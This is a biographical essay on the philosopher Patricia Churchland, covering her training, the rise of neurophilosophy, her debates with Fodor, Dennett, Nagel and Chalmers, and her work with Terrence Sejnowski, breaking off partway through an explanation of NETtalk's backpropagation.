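# Patricia Churchland: a professional biography

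## Training in philosophy and neuroscience, up to 1984

Patricia Smith Churchland (born 1943 in Oliver, British Columbia) is a Canadian-American philosopher of mind. She taught at the University of Manitoba from 1969 to 1984 and then at the University of California, San Diego. She is known for neurophilosophy, which uses the findings of neuroscience to study philosophical questions about mind, knowledge and morality. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Patricia Smith Churchland*, calls her the originator of the movement and her 1986 book *Neurophilosophy* its first major statement. Few philosophers of mind thought they needed to know about neurons when she started, but many now think they do. *Two Heads* (MacFarquhar 2007), a *New Yorker* profile of Churchland and her husband, the philosopher Paul Churchland, gives the couple part of the credit for this change.

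### Words and things

Churchland received her BA from the University of British Columbia in 1965. MacFarquhar reports that she wanted to find out what reasoning and emotion are and tried psychology first. But many psychologists of the day were behaviourists, who studied behaviour rather than inner states, while philosophers at least discussed the mind. Churchland also recalls a financial reason in her memoir, *Patricia Smith Churchland* (2024). She had thought about law and medicine but could afford neither, whereas a Woodrow Wilson Fellowship would pay for graduate work in philosophy.

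In philosophy, Churchland encountered conceptual analysis, the method of answering philosophical questions by examining what words and concepts mean. To work out what knowledge is, for example, a philosopher asks when a competent speaker would say that someone "knows" something, invents difficult cases to test the answer, and refines a definition until it fits them. The method assumes a division between conceptual truths, which hold because of what the words mean (a bachelor is unmarried), and empirical truths, which have to be checked by investigation. If the central truths about the mind are conceptual, finding them requires no experiments. Many philosophers worked this way because they believed that their disputes were misunderstandings and that clearer concepts would make for clearer thinking. Churchland thought they should have been studying things rather than words.

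Churchland took an MA in 1966 at Pittsburgh, where the department was strong in philosophy of science. There she read *Word and Object* (1960), by the Harvard philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Quine denied that anyone can draw a principled line between conceptual and empirical truth. He held that a person's beliefs are tested together against experience, and that when experience conflicts with them any belief may need revising, including one that looked true by definition. On this view, a philosopher who analyses the concept of mind is sorting through inherited beliefs about minds, some of which may be wrong. Churchland continued to hold this view. Her publication list, *Published Articles, Books, Reviews, Interviews*, starts with an abstract on logical form (1974) and a paper on Quine's account of perceptual similarity (1976), and in 2013 she wrote the foreword to a new edition of *Word and Object*.

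After one year she moved to Oxford on a British Council fellowship and received the BPhil there in 1969. The Oxford BPhil (Bachelor of Philosophy) is a graduate degree. It normally takes two years and requires examinations and a thesis, and in the 1960s it was an accepted qualification for a university post. She did not take a doctorate, and the BPhil is the last degree listed in both the MacArthur Foundation's *Patricia Smith Churchland* (1991) and her memoir.

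Oxford was the leading center of conceptual analysis, which Churchland was unhappy with and, by her own admission, bad at. Her project was on the importance of unconscious processing in decisions. The moral philosopher Philippa Foot found her a supervisor, the Plato scholar Justin Gosling. He knew nothing about the subject and was content with that, and his only obligation was to give her tea twice. She also began reading science magazines, where she found the split-brain experiments. Surgeons had cut the tissue that joins the two halves of the brain in some patients with epilepsy, and researchers then showed words to one half at a time. A patient whose right hemisphere alone received the word "hat" would deny having seen any word, but would then pick out a hat with the left hand.

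By the end she was ready to leave philosophy, perhaps for business. She credits Paul Churchland with keeping her in it, through his idea that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory and could be false. Some biographies say the two met in a class on Plato at Pittsburgh. MacFarquhar also describes a Plato class, but places it in her second undergraduate year, when she was nineteen, and her memoir also places the meeting in British Columbia. Her age rules out Pittsburgh, since she was twenty-two when she arrived there.

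Paul Churchland had a post at the University of Toronto when she finished at Oxford. By her account, the university told him that it could not hire her because women could not succeed in philosophy, and that the one woman already on the faculty was more than enough. She is the only source for this story, and her account is second-hand because the university gave its reasons to him. Jack Bailey, a friend from Pittsburgh, then helped them both get jobs in philosophy at the University of Manitoba in Winnipeg, where she started in 1969.

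### A second education in Winnipeg

Manitoba did not keep close track of what its philosophers published, and Churchland used the freedom to study the brain. She began with the thalamus, a structure deep under the cortex that relays input from every sense except smell. Her textbook showed it in slices two millimetres thick, and she could not picture them together as a solid object. By Churchland's account in *Hands On* (2021), she threw the book at the wall, cancelled her office hours and drove to the medical school to look for the head of neuroanatomy, John Baskerville Hyde.

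Hyde had studied some philosophy and shared her low opinion of conceptual analysis. Within forty minutes he offered her a place in the neuroscience lectures for first-year medical students and a human brain of her own to dissect. MacFarquhar writes that she kept the brain in the laboratory in a Tupperware pot of formaldehyde and later watched neurosurgeons operate. In the evenings she taught Paul what she had learned that day. The doctors invited her to neurology rounds, weekly meetings where they presented a patient with puzzling symptoms and argued over the case. Winnipeg had the only advanced medical facilities in a very large province, so the rare cases came there.

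She learned most about how scientists get data from a nervous system in the laboratory of Larry Jordan, who studied how the spinal cord controls walking. Jordan's group removed a cat's cerebrum under anaesthesia, held the animal upright in a sling and let its paws touch a moving treadmill. The cat could still walk, and the researchers could make it walk faster or slower by changing the speed of the treadmill or the chemical balance in the spinal cord. They used such changes to work out the circuit. Churchland was struck that no single neuron has to produce the rhythm of the steps, because the rhythm can arise from the way many neurons connect. Nobody could have learned this by thinking about the concept of walking or by studying one cell.

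Colleagues in the philosophy department were faintly bewildered, but her dean, the historian Fred Stambrook, encouraged her, and she got tenure, though the date is unclear. In her memoir, Churchland says she became an associate professor in 1972 and a full professor in 1978, while the curriculum vitae on her old San Diego faculty page listed 1977 and 1983. The later dates look more likely. She remembers being untenured while she worked at the medical school, and MacFarquhar writes that she was studying the brain there in 1974. Her publication list also begins in 1974, two years after the memoir's date for her first promotion. During this period, while dissecting brains, she began to call herself a neurophilosopher, at first as a joke.

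### Two patients and the limits of imagination

On the neurology ward, Churchland came to distrust philosophers' common argument that if nobody can conceive of a thing, it is impossible and no experiment is needed to rule it out.

One patient had suffered a small stroke in the brainstem. While explaining his condition he began to sob, and after about a minute he stopped and calmly told his audience that he had felt no sadness. Neurologists call this pseudobulbar affect, in which the damage releases reflexive crying that the patient cannot hold back. Churchland's versions of the scene vary. In *Hands On* the man is a former dean of the medical school who appears at her first neuroanatomy lecture. In MacFarquhar's account he is a neurosurgeon at neurology rounds, and in the memoir he is a stroke patient on the ward. The neurosurgeon may also have been a former dean.

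Churchland took the case as proof that despondent behaviour can occur without a despondent feeling, which she said many philosophers had called inconceivable. The case does show this, but she names none of those philosophers, and it is unclear whether many held that view. The obvious target is the behaviourist who holds that being sad consists in being disposed to act sad, yet even a behaviourist could point to the rest of the man's conduct, above all his calm, and conclude that he was not sad. Other philosophers had for years used thought experiments to separate feeling from behaviour. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued against behaviourism by describing people who feel pain and never show it. The only direct evidence that the patient felt no sadness was his own report, and Churchland would soon argue at length that such reports are unreliable. In this case, the known lesion and the many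 similar patients make the report believable.

The other patient was a dairy farmer who, after a stroke, could no longer recognise faces, including those of his wife and children and his own reflection. He was particularly sorry that he could no longer recognise the faces of his cows. He had no other symptoms. Churchland counts his case among those that philosophers would have thought impossible, though it is hard to find anyone who had argued that it was. The case is better evidence that a philosopher who divides up the mind by consulting experience and ordinary words will miss divisions that the brain has. To a healthy person, seeing a familiar face and knowing whose it is feel like one act, but a stroke can leave someone able to see the face without knowing whose it is.

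The strongest example in Churchland's argument about imagination is Anton's syndrome, in which patients are blind and do not know it. They bump into furniture and blame their lost glasses, and a patient shown two fingers may confidently report four. Churchland told MacFarquhar that she cannot imagine being blind without knowing it, but that she can conclude nothing from this, because some people are. The example refutes the rule that whatever is unimaginable is impossible. It is less effective against philosophers such as Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that no objective description of a bat's brain could convey what it is like to be a bat, because Nagel's doubt was about what human concepts can express. MacFarquhar points out that many of Churchland's opponents saw intuitions and concepts as the data that a theory of consciousness had to explain, and that most of these opponents already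 believed that the mind is in some way the brain.

### Fodor and the software of the mind

The neurologists asked her why philosophers thought they could ignore the brain. The reason was functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, so that a mind relates to a brain roughly as software does to hardware. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing, complaint and efforts to make it stop. Neurons can fill that role, and in principle silicon could too. Many philosophers concluded that they could study the mind without studying neurons, just as someone can understand a word processor by studying the program and ignoring the circuit boards.

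Churchland called this a new dualism, with software in place of the soul. Jerry Fodor, a leading functionalist of the period, had already offered a reply in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he accused behaviourists of confusing dualism with mentalism, which is only the practice of explaining behaviour by mental states. A program needs a machine to run on, but no non-physical substance. Rey (2018), in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, likewise describes Fodor's view of psychology as physicalist, though opposed to reducing psychology to lower-level science. So the charge of dualism fails if it is about what minds are made of. Churchland's complaint about method is harder to answer, because studying the software alone requires already having a fair idea of what the program's parts are. If everyday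 psychology has identified those parts wrongly, evidence from the brain may expose the mistake.

Her first extended attack on Fodor was "Fodor on Language Learning", a 1978 paper in *Synthese*. It targeted his argument that children are born with a language of thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes this idea as the claim that the brain encodes sentences of a formal language that is distinct from any spoken language and common to all human thought. Fodor argues, roughly, that a child learns the word "dog" by guessing what it applies to and checking the guess against what adults say. To guess that "dog" applies to dogs, the child must already be able to represent dogs, and so must have an inner symbol with that meaning before learning the word. The child cannot have learned the inner language in the same way, because that would have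 required a still earlier one. Fodor concludes that the inner language is innate and that learning to speak is learning to translate it.

Churchland thought the claim that every simple concept is innate was absurd as biology. It would mean that infants are born equipped to think about carburettors, an ability their ancestors had no use for. In her memoir she describes the paper as exposing bad logic and missing data, written with evolution and the brain in mind, and with some mockery of a philosopher who settled scientific questions from an armchair.

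Fodor would have said that he was following the science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* classes his 1975 case as an inference from the best scientific theories then available. His first premise was also strong: nobody can test a guess without some prior range of possible guesses. *Fodor on concepts (2013)*, a post on a linguistics blog, defends this as undeniable and notes that even Quine admitted this much had to be innate. The post locates the real controversy in a later claim, that the concepts behind single words have no parts. If "carburettor" breaks down into simpler ideas, a child can build the concept and need not be born with it. Fodor later went further and held that nobody learns any concept, and that people acquire concepts by purely biological processes. Margolis and Laurence (2011) reject this position in *Learning Matters*.

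Churchland did not deny the strong premise. Five years later she wrote that if a child had no representations before speech, "language learning is sheer magic". She did deny that those early representations must be like sentences. In 1978 neither side had the evidence to settle this question about how brains represent things.

### Dennett and language without words

She took up the question again in *Consciousness* (Churchland, 1983), a paper in the *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly*. The first half returns to her Oxford subject, how much people do without being aware of it, and describes experiments on it. In one, shoppers rated identical pairs of tights laid out on a table. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right, and explained their preference by its strength or sheerness. In another, a man blind on his left side from damage to the visual cortex could tell vertical from horizontal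 bars on that side in 29 or 30 trials out of 30, while insisting that he was guessing. Churchland concluded that introspection is a poor guide to the mind, and that people often invent explanations of their own conduct and sincerely believe them.

The second half of the paper concerns language. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind at Tufts University whom she thanks for his help, had suggested that the word "consciousness" covers two different phenomena. One comes with the capacity to say in a natural language what is going on. The other is only intelligent processing, which is what dogs and the speechless half of a divided brain have. He hypothesized that adding speech creates something new.

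Churchland first argued, following Quine, that even if the meaning of "consciousness" involves language, as some philosophers claimed, this is only a fact about the word. Physicists once took it as true by definition that space is Euclidean, but they abandoned that definition after Einstein. She then argued that speech is a test for awareness, and that a test is distinct from what it tests for. People used to determine an animal's sex by its genitals alone, but biologists now know that chromosomes and anatomy may not match. Similarly, asking whether a subject saw a flash is a convenient test for awareness in humans, but that does not justify applying it to chimpanzees.

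Churchland then cited evidence from the psychologist Gordon Gallup, who had put young wild-born chimpanzees one at a time into rooms with mirrors. At first they treated the reflection as a stranger. Within two or three days they were using it to groom places they could not otherwise see and to pick their teeth. Gallup then anaesthetised them, dabbed odourless red paint above one eyebrow, and let them look again. They touched the spot, and several inspected their fingers afterwards. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror did none of this when he marked them the same way. Churchland inferred that an animal can represent itself without words, much as it can represent the other members of its group. Monkeys failed the test, but she agreed with Gallup that passing it may require more than a simple sense of self.

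Dennett could have granted all of it. He allowed that animals do intelligent processing, and recognising one's reflection may be an example. The first half of Churchland's paper helps his case, since the more people do without awareness, the less an ape's clever behaviour proves about what it experiences. She records in a note that he had also raised the hard cases, asking what to say of children learning to speak, or of Helen Keller before she had language. Her best reply was to ask what about language could produce consciousness, and she found that nobody had explained it. The philosopher Ned Block later raised a similar objection to Dennett's claim that consciousness is a cultural construction. Block's *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?* argues that "consciousness" has several meanings, and that the claim is either implausible or trivial on each of them. Similarly, the claim that consciousness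 requires language has weak support if the word means having any experience at all, and is true by definition if it means being able to give an account of oneself.

Churchland wrote in the 1983 paper that the evidence so far did not support the thesis, but that she had not proved it false. That wording fits the evidence better than her memoir's less careful description of the paper as a demonstration of how feeble Dennett's claims were.

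### The Princeton year

She did some of this work at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where she had time to visit other researchers: Donald Griffin, a biologist who argued that animals think; Charles Gross, whose laboratory had discovered neurons that respond only to faces; and Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, who studied split-brain patients. Churchland's memoir dates the year to 1978–79, but the MacArthur Foundation and the institute's own list of scholars give 1982–83, and the Gifford Lectures' *Patricia Churchland* says she arrived in 1982. The 1983 paper supports the later date, because she signed it from both Princeton and Manitoba and thanked Griffin in it. The memoir also misdates a paper she wrote with Rick Grush on the physicist Roger Penrose, placing it in 1983, while her publication list gives 1995.

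By the early 1980s she was thinking about a book that would connect neuroscience, psychology and philosophy, and the Canada Council was paying for much of the work. She had not finished the book when she and Paul left Winnipeg for San Diego in 1984.

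## Neurophilosophy, Paul Churchland and the move to San Diego

Patricia and Paul Churchland became professors of philosophy at the University of California, San Diego, in 1984. Her memoir and the MacArthur Foundation both give this year. *Chronology*, a history of the department, lists them only from 1985–86, but it dates every appointment by its first appearance in the university catalogue, which could easily be a year after the appointment began.

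Churchland recalls that while she was unpacking her books, a prominent member of the department knocked on her door. He told her he had opposed hiring women at any rank, and her in particular because he thought her "mouthy". She laughed and offered him a glass of sherry, which he declined. Paul Churchland (2010), in *A Retrospective on 26 Years at UCSD*, remembers a department that had wooed them and that they were proud to join. The department had employed women since 1971, so the colleague was not speaking for it, and both accounts can be true.

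She could now walk from her office to the laboratories of Larry Squire and Stuart Zola, who studied memory, and to Ted Bullock's laboratory at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. She also spent time with V. S. Ramachandran, a psychologist who had arrived at about the same time. MacFarquhar describes how Ramachandran treated a patient who felt pain in a missing arm. He set up a mirror so that the reflection of the good arm appeared in place of the missing one, and told the patient to move it. The patient felt the phantom arm move, and the pain stopped. The Churchlands encouraged their graduate students to work in laboratories too. One of them, Elizabeth Buffalo, studied the hippocampus with Squire and became a neuroscientist.

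### The book of 1986

MIT Press published Patricia Churchland's *Neurophilosophy: Toward a Unified Science of the Mind-Brain* in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* calls it a major turning point in philosophers' interest in the brain. The book opens with five chapters of neuroscience for readers without Churchland's medical school training. The middle part covers philosophy of science, and the last part includes a 70-page chapter on three theories of brain function then current. In one, András Pellionisz and Rodolfo Llinás proposed that the cerebellum converts the coordinates in which the senses register a target into the coordinates in which muscles move.

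The middle part concerns reduction, the explanation of one theory by another. On the older account, a theory reduces to a second theory if its laws follow logically from the second theory's laws, given principles that connect the two vocabularies. The textbook case is temperature. The gas law is *PV = NkT*, where *P* is pressure, *V* volume, *N* the number of molecules, *k* a constant and *T* temperature. The theory of moving molecules gives *PV = (2/3)NE*, where *E* is the average kinetic energy of a molecule. Together these equations give *E = (3/2)kT*, so the temperature of a simple gas is, apart from a constant factor, the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

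Most old theories, however, are partly false, and nobody can validly deduce a false conclusion from true premises. Churchland instead adopted the philosopher Clifford Hooker's account, in which scientists use the new theory to build a counterpart of the old one and then see how closely the two match. If the match is close, they identify the old theory's entities with the new theory's, as they did with temperature. If it is poor, they drop the old entities, as they dropped caloric, the fluid once thought to flow from hot things to cold ones. Many cases fall in between. Mendel's "factor", for example, became the gene, a concept that molecular biologists later revised.

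How much of psychology will survive therefore depends on what neuroscientists find and what psychologists do in the meantime. Churchland argued that the two sciences should develop together and correct each other. In *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*, Churchland (1995) gives the example of sleep, which people had treated as one state until recordings of brain activity revealed several. She thought neuroscientists would be just as silly to ignore psychological data, which describe what the brain's mechanisms have to explain. Some critics took her to mean that neuroscience would be enough to explain the mind. In *What is Neurophilosophy and How Did Neurophilosophy Get Started?*, she replies that she had only ever called it necessary.

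The standard functionalist argument against reduction was that if humans, octopuses and perhaps machines can all feel pain, then pain cannot be identical to any one mechanism in the human brain. Churchland answered that biologists explain one domain at a time. Physiologists can explain how human hearts work even though frog hearts differ and engineers can build artificial ones. Crick and Watson would have been foolish to give up on DNA because Martians might inherit their traits through some other molecule. This is a good defence of studying the brain, but a functionalist can accept it and still ask what human pain and octopus pain have in common, which may well be their function.

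### Could there be no beliefs?

Churchland's account of reduction allows that beliefs may turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat. The argument for this possibility began with Wilfrid Sellars, who supervised Paul Churchland's dissertation at Pittsburgh. In the 1950s Sellars proposed that folk psychology, the everyday explanation of behaviour by beliefs and desires, works like a theory. It has unobserved entities and rough laws, and children have to learn it. For example, people who see a man pick up an umbrella infer that he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Their inference relies on the generalisation that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

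Paul Churchland then argued that folk psychology, like any theory, could be false. People once thought it was common sense that the earth was flat, and he thought it would be surprising if early speakers of English had found the right categories for the brain. In MacFarquhar's example, neuroscientists might find it more useful to group beliefs about cheese with a craving for dairy than with beliefs about life after death. He also argued that folk psychology has a poor record because it does not explain sleep, madness or how memory works, has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and does not connect with the biological sciences. He concluded that neuroscientists would probably replace much of it, a view called eliminative materialism.

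The philosopher Colin McGinn answered each complaint in The New York Review of Books in 1999. He argued that a theory that leaves things out may be right about the things it covers. He pointed out that arithmetic has not changed much since the Greeks either, because it is true. He also argued that folk psychology connects well with the part of cognitive science that treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols. McGinn added that people also use folk psychology to report their own thoughts, and he regarded these reports as about as secure as knowledge can be. His first two answers are convincing. The third depends on whether the symbol-manipulation account is correct, which was the point in dispute. His added point assumes that introspection is reliable, which Patricia Churchland had spent half of her 1983 paper denying.

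Her version of the view is milder than its name suggests. In the 1995 paper she defines it as materialism plus the hypothesis that many traditional explanations of behaviour are probably inadequate. She thinks the category "attitude" may disappear, while "memory" and "attention" are already being revised. She says it "remains to be seen" whether the brain contains anything like beliefs and desires, but thinks those categories will probably be revised too. According to a note, she and Paul had preferred the name "revisionary materialism" but decided not to use it. She does not deny that experience exists, and says in Prospect's *Out of mind* (2019), "I think consciousness is as real as can be." McGinn accused the couple of wavering between eliminating the mind and reducing it to the brain, but Hooker's account allows some categories to be eliminated and others reduced. The milder version is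 somewhat less interesting than the original, because few psychologists would deny that some everyday categories need revision.

A common objection to eliminative materialism is that it refutes itself. Someone who asserts that there are no beliefs presumably believes it, and expects to change other people's beliefs by giving reasons, so nobody could sincerely assert the claim if it were true. Paul Churchland answered in 1981 with a parody. In it, a defender of vital spirit, the non-physical force once thought to make things alive, argues that if his opponent is right to deny vital spirit, then the opponent has none, so he is dead and his words mean nothing. The defender assumes the disputed theory that only vital spirit can make a speaker alive, just as the objector assumes that only beliefs can make an assertion meaningful. According to her *Published Articles, Books, Reviews, Interviews*,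 Patricia Churchland published a paper on a related question that same year, "Is Determinism Self-Refuting?"

The parody defeats the simple version of the objection. But although biologists can now explain life without vital spirit, in 1981 nobody could explain what it is to assert something, or to have evidence for it, without mentioning beliefs. The Churchlands therefore needed another account of how a brain represents the world.

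### State spaces

Their proposal was the state space, which has one dimension for each neuron or unit, so that a whole pattern of activity is a single point. Colour vision gives a small example. The human eye has three types of cone cell, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each type's activity runs from 0 to 1. A tomato might produce the point (0.8, 0.3, 0.1), an orange (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and a blue sky (0.2, 0.3, 0.9). The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

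- tomato to orange: √(0² + 0.2² + 0²) = 0.2
- tomato to sky: √(0.6² + 0² + 0.8²) = 1.0

The tomato is five times closer to the orange than to the sky, which roughly fits how the colours look. The system represents the resemblance between red and orange through these distances, not through a sentence stating it.

Further neurons can turn one point into another. Suppose one cell responds to long-wave activity minus medium-wave activity, and a second to short-wave activity minus the average of the other two. The tomato's three numbers then become two, (0.5, −0.45), and the sky's become (−0.1, 0.65). The first cell separates reddish from greenish, and the second bluish from yellowish. The Churchlands suggested that much of thinking might consist of such transformations in spaces with very many dimensions. In her memoir, Churchland calls the hypothesis sketchy and says they had no idea how the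 brain would combine different spaces.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two people have the same number of neurons, so a point in one person's space does not exist in anyone else's, which makes it unclear how two people could share a concept. One reply is to compare the distances between points instead of the points themselves. Two people can share a concept of red if, in each of their spaces, tomatoes are near oranges and far from the sky. But different sets of things could have the same pattern of distances, so something else, probably the causes of the activity, has to determine what the points represent. McGinn raised the separate problem of language. He thought that a brain that understands sentences must handle something with the structure of a sentence.

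### Two authors

The couple worked out many of these ideas together but mostly published them separately. Paul told MacFarquhar that they wrote only one joint paper in their first twenty-five years, then settled on two after Patricia corrected him. Her publication list has five joint items by 1983, though three are short pieces in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. When she asked whether his name should go on a paper he had contributed a lot to, he said no, because he did not want people to say she was riding on his coattails.

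The arrangement did not entirely work. MacFarquhar notes that journals and books sometimes treat them as one person. *On the Contrary* (1998), a joint collection of essays from 1987 to 1997, may have added to the confusion. McGinn observed that Paul wrote most of it, directed his criticism at Paul, and added in brackets that Patricia seemed to agree. Their other books are separate. Paul wrote more about the nature of theories and the future of folk psychology, and Patricia wrote more about what neuroscientists had found.

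Their borrowing is sometimes visible, as in the 1995 paper, where she credits Paul with noticing a mistake in a Betty Crocker microwave cookbook in their kitchen. The cookbook explains that microwaves make the molecules in food move faster, and that the molecules then rub together and cause heat. But the faster motion is itself the heat. She used the example against the philosopher John Searle, who held that brain activity causes consciousness and is not identical to it. Scientists accept an identity when it makes explanations simpler, and she predicted that they would eventually accept one between awareness and brain activity.

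### "Loathed or ignored"

Churchland writes in her memoir that established philosophers mostly "loathed or ignored" *Neurophilosophy*. She told MacFarquhar that when she first talked about the brain at philosophy conferences, she felt that everyone was laughing at her.

Philosophers do not appear to have ignored *Neurophilosophy*. The philosophy journal *Inquiry* ran a symposium on the book in 1986, and her *Replies to comments* (1986) runs to 32 pages. In 1988 she answered two more critics in *Biology and Philosophy*. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy, lists 755 citations of the book and quotes Daniel Dennett, who called it wise and a pleasure to read, although she had attacked his view of consciousness three years earlier. Philosophers had noticed her before 1986. *The Philosopher's Annual*, an anthology of the year's best papers, reprinted one of her papers from 1980, and the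 Society for Philosophy and Psychology's *Past Presidents* lists her for 1985, after Fodor, Ned Block and Dennett.

The word "loathed" is harder to check, because contempt at conferences is rarely documented. The profession had honoured her by 26 March 1993, when she gave the presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, the main professional body for American philosophers. Paul held the same office nine years later. Her presidency doesn't rule out a hostile reception in 1986, and she has written elsewhere that the hostility has mostly abated.

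Block made a different criticism in his review of her 2002 textbook *Brain-Wise*, that she paid too little attention to her opponents' current arguments. The dispute over consciousness gives this criticism some support. Block granted that some of her views had entered mainstream philosophy, but wrote that "she is not part of it", and that she treated conceptual questions as an antiphilosophical scientist would. MacFarquhar reports that the review wounded her, and that by 2007 she had not given a paper to a philosophy department in about five years.

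### Bats, zombies and what people can imagine

In his 1974 paper about the bat, Nagel argued that scientists make a description more objective by removing whatever depends on a particular point of view. This works for lightning, which is the same thing for a human and a Martian. But an experience is how things are from a point of view, so removing the point of view seems to remove the experience. Nagel left open the possibility that experiences are brain processes, but concluded that nobody yet understands what that would mean.

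David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, went further in the 1990s. He asks his readers to imagine a zombie, a creature physically identical to a human being that talks and plays the flute but has no experience at all. His argument has three steps:

1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that their description contains no contradiction.
2. If they are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If they are possible, the physical facts do not guarantee consciousness, so consciousness is something over and above them.

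Chalmers suggests that consciousness may be a basic feature of the universe, like mass. MacFarquhar credits him with reviving a problem that philosophers had ignored for decades. In a comment on *The Churchlands in the New Yorker*, a blog post about MacFarquhar's profile, Chalmers countered that philosophers had never stopped paying attention to consciousness.

Churchland replies to both men that what people can or cannot imagine is a psychological fact about them. She can imagine running faster than light or waking up as a newly hatched chicken, but that is not evidence that either is possible. Vitalists could not imagine how dead molecules might make a living thing, and they were wrong to think it impossible. In her presidential address she offered research instead, such as Llinás's proposal that consciousness depends on two linked sets of circuits between the thalamus and the cortex, active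 about forty times a second. He proposed that the circuits are uncoupled in deep sleep, coupled but largely closed to the senses in dreaming, and coupled and open to the senses in waking.

Like her case of Anton's syndrome, this works against anyone who treats the unimaginable as impossible. It misses Nagel's point, and Chalmers has a good answer. He agrees that nobody can run faster than light. Imagining it shows only that the speed limit is a law of nature and not a truth of logic, and he needs to show only the same about the link between the brain and consciousness. He accepts that in the actual world a brain like Churchland's always comes with experience, but thinks an extra law connects the two. Churchland is therefore wrong when she says in her memoir that he makes consciousness independent of the brain. He also rejects the comparison with vitalism. The vitalists doubted that molecules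 could carry out growth, reproduction and metabolism, and when biologists showed how they do, nothing remained to explain. If neuroscientists explained everything a brain does, people could still ask why any of it comes with experience. Block, who sides with Churchland against dualism, thought she had not dealt with this answer.

She would do better to attack the second step. Someone who knows no physics can conceive of heat without molecular motion, but heat is molecular motion. Chalmers would say that this person is imagining something else that feels hot, and that no similar confusion is possible with pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Churchland's answer to Searle applies here. The brain models its own activity just as it models the outside world, and its model of itself may be wrong about what experience is. The dispute is therefore over whether introspection reveals the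 nature of an experience or only the fact of having one. Neither side has settled this, and Llinás's circuits would not settle it, because Chalmers could accept them as the physical side of his extra law.

### Philosophers and the brain in 2026

Many philosophers of mind now work with neuroscience, but by no means all do. De Brigard (2026), in *Gualtiero Piccinini, Neurocognitive Foundations of the Mind*, reviews fourteen chapters by contributors who think neuroscience makes a profound difference to the philosophy of mind. He warns that "a sizable group" of philosophers of mind still think it makes none. Some of them use psychology and cognitive science but take little interest in the brain, and others dismiss empirical science altogether. De Brigard sides with the contributors and gives no figures, so his claim is an informed impression.

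The old argument with functionalism also continues in the volume. Marcin Miłkowski argues against philosophers who say that explanations of what the mind does are independent of brain mechanisms, and that details of the mechanisms can at most confirm them. He argues that the details can confirm an explanation only if it depends on them; otherwise they are merely consistent with it. State spaces have become a standard tool. In another chapter, Luis Favela describes the activity of whole populations of neurons as paths through a space with only a few dimensions. But he belongs to a school of psychology that is wary of inner representations, and De Brigard asks why the dimensions of such a space should not count as representations.

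## The Salk Institute, Terrence Sejnowski and the MacArthur Fellowship

Scientists welcomed Churchland more readily than philosophers did. Francis Crick, who had discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson and later turned to studying consciousness, met her at a conference in the early 1980s. Paul Churchland told MacFarquhar that Crick was amazed to find a philosopher who shared all his prejudices. Crick invited her to the Salk Institute, a biological research centre near the San Diego campus, then invited Paul as well, and they stayed for five days.

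After *Neurophilosophy* came out, Crick and Jonas Salk, the founder of the Salk Institute, arranged for Churchland to become an adjunct professor there alongside her university job. Most biographies date the appointment to 1989. Her memoir lists it from 1994, but that is too late, because she already had the title in the author's note to *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland 1990), an article she and Paul wrote for the January 1990 issue of *Scientific American*.

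Churchland and Crick were still meeting every week when he knew he was dying, but they never agreed on how to study consciousness. He wanted to look for its neural correlates, the brain activity that accompanies conscious experience. She thought scientists would have to explain attention, memory, perception and emotion first, and that consciousness would then "sort of just fall out".

Her main collaborator was Terrence Sejnowski, a physicist turned neuroscientist whom she had met at Johns Hopkins University. She dates his move to the Salk to 1989, but they were already working together by then, since *Published Articles, Books, Reviews, Interviews* lists two papers by them in *Science* in 1988. She became an informal but regular member of his laboratory, where Crick introduced the Cambridge custom of daily afternoon tea. People from other laboratories dropped in, and the regulars coaxed or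 bullied almost every visitor into talking about the large, vague questions behind their experiments.

### A network that learned to pronounce English

The Churchlands had thought a lot about how a brain might turn one pattern of activity into another, but unlike Sejnowski, they had never built a network that did it. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, an artificial neural network. Such a network is a computer model made of simple connected units, and it learns by changing the strengths of its connections. English spelling was a good test because its rules have so many exceptions. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have". Commercial systems of the time looked up irregular words in a table and applied handwritten rules to the rest. NETtalk began with random connection strengths and no rules of pronunciation.

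The network had three layers. The input layer took in seven characters of text at a time and had 203 units, 29 for each character (26 letters and three signs for punctuation and word boundaries). These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. Most of the output units stood for features of a speech sound, such as where in the mouth a speaker makes it. The network had to give the sound of the middle character, using the three on either side as context, and then the text moved along by one character. A commercial synthesiser turned the results into audible speech.

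The network had 16,240 connections (203 × 80) into its hidden layer and 2,080 (80 × 26) out of it. Each of the 309 units also had an adjustable threshold, for a total of 18,629 adjustable numbers. Sejnowski and Rosenberg set these numbers by backpropagation, which trains a network by passing its output error backwards to adjust each connection.

A speaker makes the "c" in "cat" at the back of the mouth, so the output unit for that position should give 1. In this example, which uses invented numbers, it gives 0.6.

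- The error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The algorithm multiplies this by the unit's sensitivity, meaning how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. For this kind of unit that is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24, so the error signal is 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096.
- If a hidden unit connects to this output unit with a strength of 0.5, its share of the error is 0.5 × 0.096 = 0.048. The algorithm adds up its shares from all 26 output units and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's own sensitivity.
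- Each connection then changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the activity of the unit it comes from.

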